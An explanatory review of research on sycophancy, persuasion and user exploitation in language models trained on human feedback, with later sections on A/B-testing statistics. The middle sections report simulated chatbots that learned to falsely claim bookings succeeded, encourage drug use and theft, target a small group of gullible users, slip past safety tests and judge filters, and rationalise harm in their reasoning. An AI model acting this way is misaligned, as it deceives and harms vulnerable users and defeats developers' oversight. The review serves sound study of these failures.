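Sycophancy is the best-known error that researchers attribute to raters. The usual evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed people's choices between pairs of answers in a public Anthropic dataset. A statistical model based on 23 features of each pair correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of new pairs, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else equal, people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

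Agreeing with someone isn't always a mistake, because the person may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked for this in three datasets of human preferences, including Anthropic's. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreement was appropriate.

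But some cases are more worrying than the averages. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points in favour of disagreement in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such differences may come from how each project chose its raters and worded their task. If so, developers can partly control this evaluator error.

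Even a weak preference can have a large effect under enough optimisation pressure. Leaving out ties, people in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.35. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result that ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by

$$e^{\beta r}$$

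before rescaling the total to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the pressure. If every agreeing answer had the same advantage of 0.35, the odds of agreement would rise by a factor of about 1.43 for each unit of β. A model that agreed half the time would agree 85% of the time at β = 5. This is only an illustration, since agreeable answers may have won partly because they were better.

The rise is less clear in real models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each main stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training, when the models had learned from ordinary text and example conversations. On every measure, their scores at that point were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the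 nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training and 81.8% after it. Agreement rose to 93.5% after a further training stage that rewarded checkable answers and used no human ratings. A second model, SmolLM3, already agreed 91.8% of the time before preference training, so its rate had little room to rise.

These results don't rule out the possibility that human feedback contributes to flattery. The example conversations may include answers by older chatbots that had learned from human ratings, and the three models learned directly from fixed sets of preferences instead of training for a long time against a reward model. But the results are evidence that a model can learn to flatter before its first round of feedback.

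An AI judge can also add a preference for agreement that raters never expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions.

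### When persuasion is the goal

While Wen and colleagues got persuasive answers when they wanted correct ones, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made models persuasive on purpose and measured how this affected their accuracy, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

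To train for persuasion, they used one batch of about 56,000 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n with measured opinion change in place of approval.

The method added 2.3 points to the opinion change that open models produced. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models may write more uniform replies, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

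Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27%. This prompt worked better than seven others, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims.

Accuracy fell at the same time. In the open models, selecting replies with the reward model cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In a newer version of GPT-4o, the prompt for facts and evidence cut that share from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of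 which 16% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product and not what persuaded people. When they told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect on persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

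Persuasion isn't exploitation in itself. If someone changes their mind because a chatbot told them something true and relevant, their judgement has improved. Most of the claims in these conversations were accurate.

But the model was rewarded for changing opinions, whichever position it had to argue for. If a model could move people equally far towards either of two opposite conclusions, at least some of that movement would be away from the truth. Political questions often have no agreed answer, so this experiment can't separate good persuasion from bad the way Wen and colleagues could with an answer key.

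Falsehood had no extra effect, but if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, people aren't discounting them, which is an evaluator error. Selecting a system for opinion change then neither favours nor discourages false claims in themselves, but the system will produce more of them if making more claims also means making more false ones.

Persuasion counts as exploitation to the extent that people change their minds because of claims they would reject after checking. Researchers could measure this by showing participants which claims were false and asking for their opinions again. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after the first experiment and found that 36–42% of the original effect remained, but true claims could produce lasting persuasion as easily as false ones.

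## How quickly does a system learn to exploit users who rate it?

Companies can also train a chatbot on ratings from its ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under its replies. Users give this feedback for free and keep giving it, so a company can afford many more feedback rounds than with paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) simulated this kind of training. The chatbot started to behave harmfully within a few rounds. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, it learned to identify those users and behave harmfully only with them.

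### Training on simulated users

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. In most of the experiments the same model also played the users. Each round went like this:

1. The chatbot talks with thousands of simulated users. Each conversation starts from a different situation, which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
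2. The user model puts itself in the user's place and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The chatbot learns nothing from the rest.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The updated chatbot then starts the next round.

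The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas RLHF usually needs two replies to the same question. KTO also doesn't need a reward model, so any exploit the chatbot finds relies on evaluator error, not reward-model error.

Williams and colleagues ran the training in four settings, covering 28 topics in all.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
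|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To claim that the booking worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user can't decide whether to do something risky | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
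| Politics | The user asks for an opinion in a way that reveals their own | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medication from work, sell it, and replace it after a big win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In an advice conversation, an organ transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug, and the chatbot suggested taking a break from it.

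The ratings went wrong for different reasons. The therapy and politics users liked agreement. The booking users would have hated the lie, but they rated the conversation before they could discover it. In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience at first, which made them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore get better ratings by changing what people did, as well as by telling them what they wanted to hear.

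### How many rounds did it take?

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all conversations, though it behaved badly in some in the advice setting and tended to agree with users about politics. Williams and colleagues report that the chatbot learned harmful behaviours "within just a few iterations" and that these became more extreme as training continued.

The whole training run was probably short too. According to the researchers' post about the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, they never reused a starting situation within a run. They had 3,200 situations for each topic and seem to have used 160 per round, so they would have run out after 20 rounds.

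We can estimate the amount of feedback from the same figures. The booking setting had four topics, so each round had 640 conversations, of which 40 got a thumbs up and 40 a thumbs down. Five rounds would supply 400 labels, fewer than half the number of comparisons used to teach OpenAI's simulated robot to do a backflip. The labels carry more information than you would expect from their number, because picking the best and worst conversations requires rating all 640. But telling the chatbot whether each conversation was among the best, the worst or neither takes at most about 430 bits per round, or roughly 270 bytes over five rounds.

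Williams and colleagues were surprised that the chatbot learned to exploit users so quickly, because the training method, KTO, had no special way of searching for new behaviours. It could only reinforce replies that the chatbot already gave by chance, and safety training had made the highest-rated replies very rare. The researchers suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between replies that are all fairly harmless. If a reply with one fewer warning gets a slightly better rating, the next round starts from a chatbot that gives fewer warnings, and some of its replies will have fewer still.

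If that's right, repeated rounds matter here in a way they didn't for the programming model that learned to pass simple tests. A single batch of feedback covers only the original chatbot's replies, and almost none of those would encourage a pharmacist to steal. Each new round collects ratings on replies a little further from those the original chatbot gives. To measure the effect of repeated rounds, researchers would have to train another chatbot on the same number of labels, collected in one batch.

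The result doesn't seem to depend on one model or training method. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, training the model only to imitate the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Singling out 2% of users

In the experiments so far, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That's a reasonable assumption for booking, since no user can see the error, but many people in therapy would rate a chatbot higher for telling them an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful plans, and the others gave good ratings for appropriate advice.

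The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, like the memory that some chatbots keep between conversations. Profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and still gave the rest appropriate advice.

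The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. In one, he was willing to look into the causes of his anger, and the chatbot offered to help him do so. In the other, he believed the chatbot was never wrong, and the same chatbot told him that his family and staff were to blame and that he should show them who was boss.

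According to the post, the share of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how harmful the chatbot became towards them. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training text. A large service would have plenty of examples of even very unusual users.

The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues ran further tests in which half of the users were gameable:

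- When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned that users who liked red rewarded harmful replies and users who liked blue didn't. It learned this faster than it had with gullibility.
- When there were no profiles but the first messages differed clearly, it also learned faster.
- When the first messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell users apart from one message, but did better after a second.
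- When users started with identical messages, it had to rely on how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

The colour result shows that the chatbot can learn to single out vulnerable users from any detail that correlates with how they rate it, even one that doesn't explain why they are vulnerable. The researchers think an explicit mention of gullibility may even have slowed its learning, because safety training made it more careful with such users.

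### When does targeting pay?

A simple calculation shows why information about users matters so much. Suppose that a harmful reply gains $a$ rating points with a gameable user and loses $b$ points with anyone else. If the chatbot's information about a user implies a probability $p$ that the user is gameable, then a harmful reply raises the expected rating only if

$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers any other user's rating by one point ($a = b = 1$). If the chatbot can't tell which users are gameable, giving everyone harmful replies changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, so training will discourage it. If the chatbot can identify gameable users perfectly, it can give harmful replies only to them, which raises the average by 0.02 points.

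A chatbot that identifies gameable users imperfectly may not gain from targeting them. With the rates from the last experiment, 75% and 20%, it gains about 0.28 points on average when half of the users are gameable. It loses about 0.18 when only 2% are, because most of the people it misjudges belong to the other 98%. In this example, targeting raises the average only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the chatbot's behaviour towards users it can't easily classify to depend on how many of them are gameable.

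A small vulnerable group is therefore fairly safe as long as its members are hard to recognise. A detailed user profile can remove that protection, and so can a strong reaction from the group. If gameable users care ten times as much about approval as others care about good advice, a clue that someone is gameable only has to be about five times as common among them as among other users.

An average rating can also hide the harm. If 2% of users raise their rating from 4 to 9 because the chatbot now approves of their drug use, the average goes up by 0.1, which looks like a small improvement to the product. Someone who reads 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

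Standard safety tests didn't detect the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot's score went from 0.14 to 0.13 on one sycophancy test and from 0.12 to 0.10 on a toxicity test (lower is better on both). The test questions didn't include profiles of gameable users, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour.

### Why paid raters are harder to target

A chatbot in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. Williams and colleagues point out that it can therefore learn only tactics that work on raters on average, whereas a chatbot trained on its users' ratings can adapt to the person who is both talking to it and rating it.

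Paid raters also have less personal stake. The pharmacist wants to hear that stealing is fine, but a paid rater who reads the same conversation probably doesn't. Any signs of gullibility in the pharmacist's messages are also evidence about the pharmacist, not the rater. This advantage shrinks if raters chat with the model themselves and then rate its replies, because their own messages can reveal what they like. Some companies collect feedback this way.

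Anonymity doesn't help with weaknesses that everyone shares. A paid rater who can't see the booking error will believe the lie just as a user would, and raters who are short of time can misjudge which answers are correct. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, Carroll (2024) said that information about particular users or raters lets a model exploit their individual weaknesses, but that it will learn about common weaknesses from the feedback with or without that information.

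### Two remedies that didn't work well

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when 75% of the training data was safety data.

A therapy chatbot whose training included safety data scored better than the original model on tests of sycophancy (0.06, compared with 0.14) and toxicity (0.04, compared with 0.12). A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that training had made the chatbot safer, but it was still encouraging drug use.

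The second remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the best-rated conversations and remove any in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a list of written principles, one with a strict threshold on a five-point harm scale, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

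In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk people out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned being worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention the error and suggested a shorter film or a trailer first. The user would eventually have discovered a fake booking, but might never realise that this advice was a way to avoid admitting an error.

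The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many of the subtler cases, so they stayed in the training data. The judge missed them even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding an error counted as deception.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. In their post, the researchers suggest this may have happened because, among the conversations that passed the filter, those slightly closer to encouraging the user still got higher ratings. The chatbot may have extrapolated from this pattern to replies that the filter would have removed. If so, deleting every bad example wouldn't be enough. Developers would also have to keep slightly worse replies from consistently getting higher ratings than slightly better ones, which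 is much harder.

Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole because when developers detect and remove one form of manipulation, the incentive remains, so another form appears that is harder to detect. Repeated correction worked better for the counselling model that began most of its replies with "Okay", but that habit was easy to spot and didn't depend on who the user was.

Developers may not be able to detect exploitation by reading a chatbot's reasoning. Williams and colleagues asked trained chatbots to write out their reasons before answering. Occasionally a chatbot wrote that it would take advantage of a user's dependence, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the user's profile included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot wrote out its reasoning and still recommended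 the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. Its training had never involved written reasoning, so it had not been directly rewarded for such excuses.

Two other ideas remain open. After Carroll's talk, a listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude their ratings. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers said that running safety tests with each user's stored profile would probably be cheap enough, and would catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

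### Were the simulated users realistic?

The main objection is that no real person took part. The instructions for a gameable user with a spending problem, for example, described someone who wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. The booking tool failed every time, and risky choices always turned out well at first. What a chatbot learns from users like these may be weak evidence of what it would learn from real ones.

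Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since the chatbot learned to target a group of 2%. They also say that an experiment on real users would be very expensive and might be unethical, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that could encourage people to harm themselves. They point to the study by Wen and colleagues, in which real evaluators became easier to mislead after training, although the stakes there were lower.

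This is a good answer to whether such behaviour can emerge, but it doesn't settle how quickly it would emerge with real users. The simulated users rated every conversation, and gameable users consistently rewarded the same thing. Real people often don't rate replies, and their ratings are noisy. If only one conversation in twenty got a rating, the 640 ratings in a round of the booking experiment would take 12,800 conversations. That would slow down a small company, but an app with millions of daily users could collect that many ratings very quickly. The behaviour could still emerge within a few rounds, even if each round needed far more conversations.

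### An early live system: Chai

Companies were already training chatbots on user behaviour before this experiment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Chai Research made its chatbots more engaging. Chai's app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The team took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is now very old, and trained it further on novels and other literature.

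The training labels came from what users did in the app, not from asking people to compare answers. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. Other versions used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies, or counted a reply as bad if the user asked for a different one. A small reward model learned to predict these labels, and the app used it to choose the highest-scoring of n candidate replies, with n = 4 in the main experiments.

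Irvine and colleagues tested this on live users, comparing groups with and without the reward model. Conversations were up to 70% longer with the best version. In a separate test that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, the method raised the share who kept coming back by more than 30%.

The gain in conversation length also depended on the amount of feedback, which ranged from 62,000 labelled replies to 24 million. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, so returns diminished quickly. Going from 2.4 million replies to 24 million added about as much as going from 62,000 to 620,000. The largest dataset made conversations about 50% longer, although about 14 points of this came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation.

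All of this took little more than one round of feedback. Chai collected its data, trained reward models and tested them on users. It planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model repeatedly on the new conversations, but had not yet done so.

Longer conversations aren't necessarily a sign of exploitation. People may have stayed because the chatbot was more fun, which was the purpose of the app. But the study didn't separately measure whether users were better off, so its results don't show whether they stayed out of enjoyment or unhealthy habit.

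Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One case involved Chai, and they think its training for engagement may have contributed. A few well-known cases are weak evidence that such training contributes to harm, since we don't know how often these conversations happen on platforms that don't train this way.

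### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, a much larger service, ChatGPT, had the same problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

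OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and pleased users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

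Stored information about users may also have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence that it happened broadly. This is weaker than the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, and OpenAI's account does not show that the model treated a vulnerable minority differently from other users.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how people used the product. The results suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the test results and released the update.

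The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Like a fresh panel of raters, it could show that the training worked on new people, but not whether the training left them better off.

OpenAI noticed a problem about two days after the full release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users and staff could evidently recognise the problem after seeing enough of the model's replies. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A click records only a user's first reaction to a flattering reply, which they may enjoy even if they are tired of the flattery by the end of the week.

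The episode suggests that a single update can be enough to make a model sycophantic, since this update introduced users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI didn't say how many ratings it used. It also made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, so we can't tell how sycophantic the model would have become from the ratings alone.

Even an effect limited to 2% of users would have reached 10 million people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that it would block a future release if it had concerns about the model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good.

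## What have large A/B testing programmes found?

Websites had used A/B testing for more than a decade before an A/B test failed to stop OpenAI's sycophantic update. Large websites test one change after another on roughly the same users and keep the changes that raise a metric such as clicks or sales. These testing programmes are a long-running example of repeated optimisation against one human population.

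Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report that Microsoft now runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year. In 2018, thirteen organisations combined tested about 100,000 variants in a year. In 2013, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had over 250 tests running on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them at once. Testing the same people repeatedly can lead a company to fit their quirks, but what works in a test with millions of users probably works on people in general.

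Several researchers on Kohavi's team, who have reviewed thousands of A/B tests, say that a change typically moves its metric by less than 1%, and rarely by more than 2 or 3%. These are relative changes, or "lifts". If 5% of visitors buy something and a new page raises this to 5.05%, the lift is 1%.

Airbnb ran 250 tests on its search results over a year and a half, and together they raised conversion by 6%. The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies that about 20 of the 250 (8%) succeeded. Kohavi and colleagues report a similar median success rate of 10% across several organisations.

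### How the best result grows with the number of tests

Suppose the true effects of a company's ideas follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of 100 ideas will be about 2.5σ above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9σ. Testing a hundred times as many ideas therefore increases the best idea's margin over the average by only about half.

Now suppose that the effects have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an effect larger than t is c/t^α for some constant c. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means more extreme results. Among N ideas, about Nc/t^α will have effects larger than t. The best idea is roughly where this number falls to one, which gives

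$$t_{\text{best}} \approx (cN)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 1.5, a hundred times as many tests raise the best result by a factor of 100^(1/1.5), or about 22.

| Distribution of true effects | Best result with 10 times as many tests | With 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (starting from 100 tests) | 1.3 times as large | 1.5 times |
| Heavy tail, α = 4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Heavy tail, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
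| Heavy tail, α = 1.15 | 7.4 times | 55 times |

These figures concern the best idea in the pool, which a noisy test may not identify. They also leave out that a website can keep many successful changes at once. If the ideas don't get worse as more are tested and their effects add up, a hundred times as many tests produce a hundred times the total gain, even if the effects follow a bell curve. Some of that gain could come from exploiting users, so a large testing programme could exploit them a great deal without finding any single change with a large effect.

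### Heavy tails at Bing

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied about 1,500 tests at Bing to find out how the effects of real ideas are distributed. The average test had 19.4 million users and lasted 11 days. With tests of that length, someone who is always in 15 at once would go through about 500 a year. The main metric was the success rate, the share of searches in which users' behaviour suggested they had found what they were looking for.

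Most changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, less than half as wide as it would be under a bell curve with the same standard deviation (0.063%). The largest effect was 1.5%, or 24 standard deviations from the average, which would essentially never happen under a bell curve.

The measured effects include noise, so Azevedo and colleagues treated each one as a true effect plus a bell-curve error of known size. The distribution of true effects that made the whole set of results most probable had a tail exponent of 1.15.

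An exponent below 2 implies infinite variance. The standard deviation doesn't converge as more tests come in, because occasionally a new result is far larger than the earlier ones. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so its true variance must be finite. The estimate describes the pattern over the range of effects that Bing has seen.

The figure of 1.15 comes from a 2018 draft, and the team later revised it. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), an overview by most of the same researchers, gives Bing's exponent as about 1.31. That still implies infinite variance, but running a hundred times as many tests would improve the best result about 34-fold instead of 55-fold. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, the version published in 2020, reaches the same practical conclusion as the draft, that simple changes to how Bing chooses and sizes its tests could make it more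 productive. A later version of the paper, quoted in the marketing newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of Bing's historical gains to the top 2% of ideas.

Software faults could make the tails look heavier than they are. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test by the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia. A donation box with rounded corners seemed to do 15% worse than a square one. Staff found this implausible, and an outside statistician traced it to a fault that had unbalanced the two groups. Azevedo and colleagues removed any test that showed signs of such problems, but even a few undetected faults among the most extreme results could affect the estimate.

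They also warn against applying the Bing result to newer products or other settings. But their 2019 overview cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay, so Bing is probably not unique.

Bing's heavy tail could come from quality, evaluator error or both. Either way, the biggest gain in about 1,500 tests was 1.5%, so even an extreme result can be small in absolute terms.

### The winner's curse

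Some published effects are much larger. In a test published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2023, changing a website's square elements to rounded ones raised the click rate by 55%. The test had only 919 visits. Of 445 visits to the square version, 32 led to a click (7.2%), compared with 53 of 474 visits to the rounded version (11.2%).

Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites, one for a SeaWorld theme park and two for Norwegian shops. Each test had between 1.9 and 2.9 million users. Clicks were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73% higher with rounded buttons, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The combined increase was 0.21%, less than a two-hundredth of the increase originally claimed.

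Kohavi and colleagues think the original result was probably an instance of the winner's curse. When people pick out impressive results, they tend to pick ones that luck has exaggerated, and smaller tests need more luck to look impressive.

The original test had 919 visits and a click rate of 7%. With those numbers, chance typically moves the measured lift by about 24 percentage points in either direction, and a result has to be about twice that far from zero to be statistically significant. The test could therefore have passed only with a measured lift of roughly 46% or more. If the true effect was tiny, almost all of that lift would have been luck.

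Suppose a thousand websites each run a test of this size on a change that really does raise clicks by 2%. About 950 will find nothing significant. About 30 will find a significant gain, averaging 56%, or 28 times the true effect. The other 20 will find a significant loss. If only the websites with significant gains publish their results, readers will see about 30 studies that agree with each other and all greatly overstate the effect.

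A bigger test is the obvious remedy. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of users needed in each group is about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the metric between users. At a 7.2% click rate, detecting a 10% lift takes over 20,000 users per group, and detecting a 2% lift takes about 516,000. For the 0.21% that rounded corners may actually achieve, it would take about 47 million.

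The same project checked four popular design tips, which concerned rounded buttons, page speed, coupon-code fields and buttons that stay on screen as the user scrolls. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight replications, with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

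Some of these tips may work better on other websites, as the researchers acknowledge. But the replications are strong evidence that a published list of "proven" design tricks is a poor guide to how people can be influenced. Experienced testers seem to know this already. Before the results from the Norwegian shops came in, Kohavi and colleagues asked 87 people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests to predict the effect of rounded corners, and the median prediction was 0.1%.

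The winner's curse affects large tests too. If a programme tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and has an 80% chance of detecting each real improvement, it will find about 80 of them. If the other 900 ideas have no effect, about 22 will look like significant improvements by chance, so roughly 22% of the apparent winners will be false. With tests as weak as the 919-visit one, the programme would find about 3 real improvements and the same 22 false ones, so nearly nine in ten winners would be false.

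When true effects have heavy tails, small measured gains should be discounted proportionally more than large ones. In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a typical Bing test with 20 million users. If the measured gain is 0.054%, the best estimate of the true gain is only 0.01%, because most ideas do so little that luck is the more likely explanation. If the measured gain is 0.081%, the best estimate is 0.05%. A 50% larger measured gain therefore makes the estimate five times as large. If true effects followed a bell curve, the best estimate would be the same fraction of the measured gain, whatever its size.

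### Many weak tests or a few strong ones?

A company with a fixed number of users has to decide how to divide them among tests. The 919-visit example shows what can go wrong with small tests. About a million users are enough for one test with a good chance of detecting a 2% lift. If the company divided the same users among more than a thousand tests, most would find no significant effect, and a few dozen would produce false positives or exaggerated effects.

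The answer also depends on the tail. Azevedo and colleagues prove that, when data are scarce and the average idea is slightly harmful, the dividing line is a tail exponent of 3. Their informal argument goes like this. The noise in a test with n users is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the company adopts only ideas that measure far above the noise, so that it catches true effects larger than some threshold proportional to 1/√n. In a tail with exponent α, the average gain from a test is then proportional to

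$$n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

With α = 4, halving the size of each test cuts its average gain by 65%, so even with twice as many tests, the total gain falls by 29%. With α = 1.5, halving the size cuts the average gain by only 16%, and twice as many tests raise the total by 68%. The loss per test is smaller in this case because most of the value is in a few huge effects, which even a rough test can detect.

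Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a Bing test with 1 million users would capture about 75% of the value of one with 20 million. They recommend testing more ideas, partly because Bing's teams are poor at predicting which ones will work. By their estimate, the average idea slightly lowers the success rate, so the improvement comes from selecting ideas based on how users respond.

Small tests can also be worthwhile without heavy tails. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves to the effects in three testing programmes at Netflix. They chose the bell curve for convenience, so this isn't evidence that Netflix's tails are thin. Assuming 250 million users to divide among tests and no cost per test, they calculated that one programme should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it did. Its tests had several million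 users each, far more than a test needs to be useful.

They also found that Netflix should adopt changes on much weaker evidence. Under the usual standard, a company adopts a change only if a result that good would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. In their calculation, the best threshold was closer to 50%, and in a simulation, using the 5% threshold could mean losing nearly 80% of the possible gains. A company that adopts nearly every change with a positive result will make many small mistakes, but its metric will rise on average.

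This advice is weaker when losses matter more than gains or when changes are expensive to adopt. For the same programme, the 5% rule would be right if losses mattered about 60 times as much as gains, or if adopting a change cost about nine times the size of the average idea's effect. Small tests are also less attractive when the company can adopt only one of the variants. The best result then grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of ideas, so the gain from testing more ideas soon becomes too small to make up for the extra noise.

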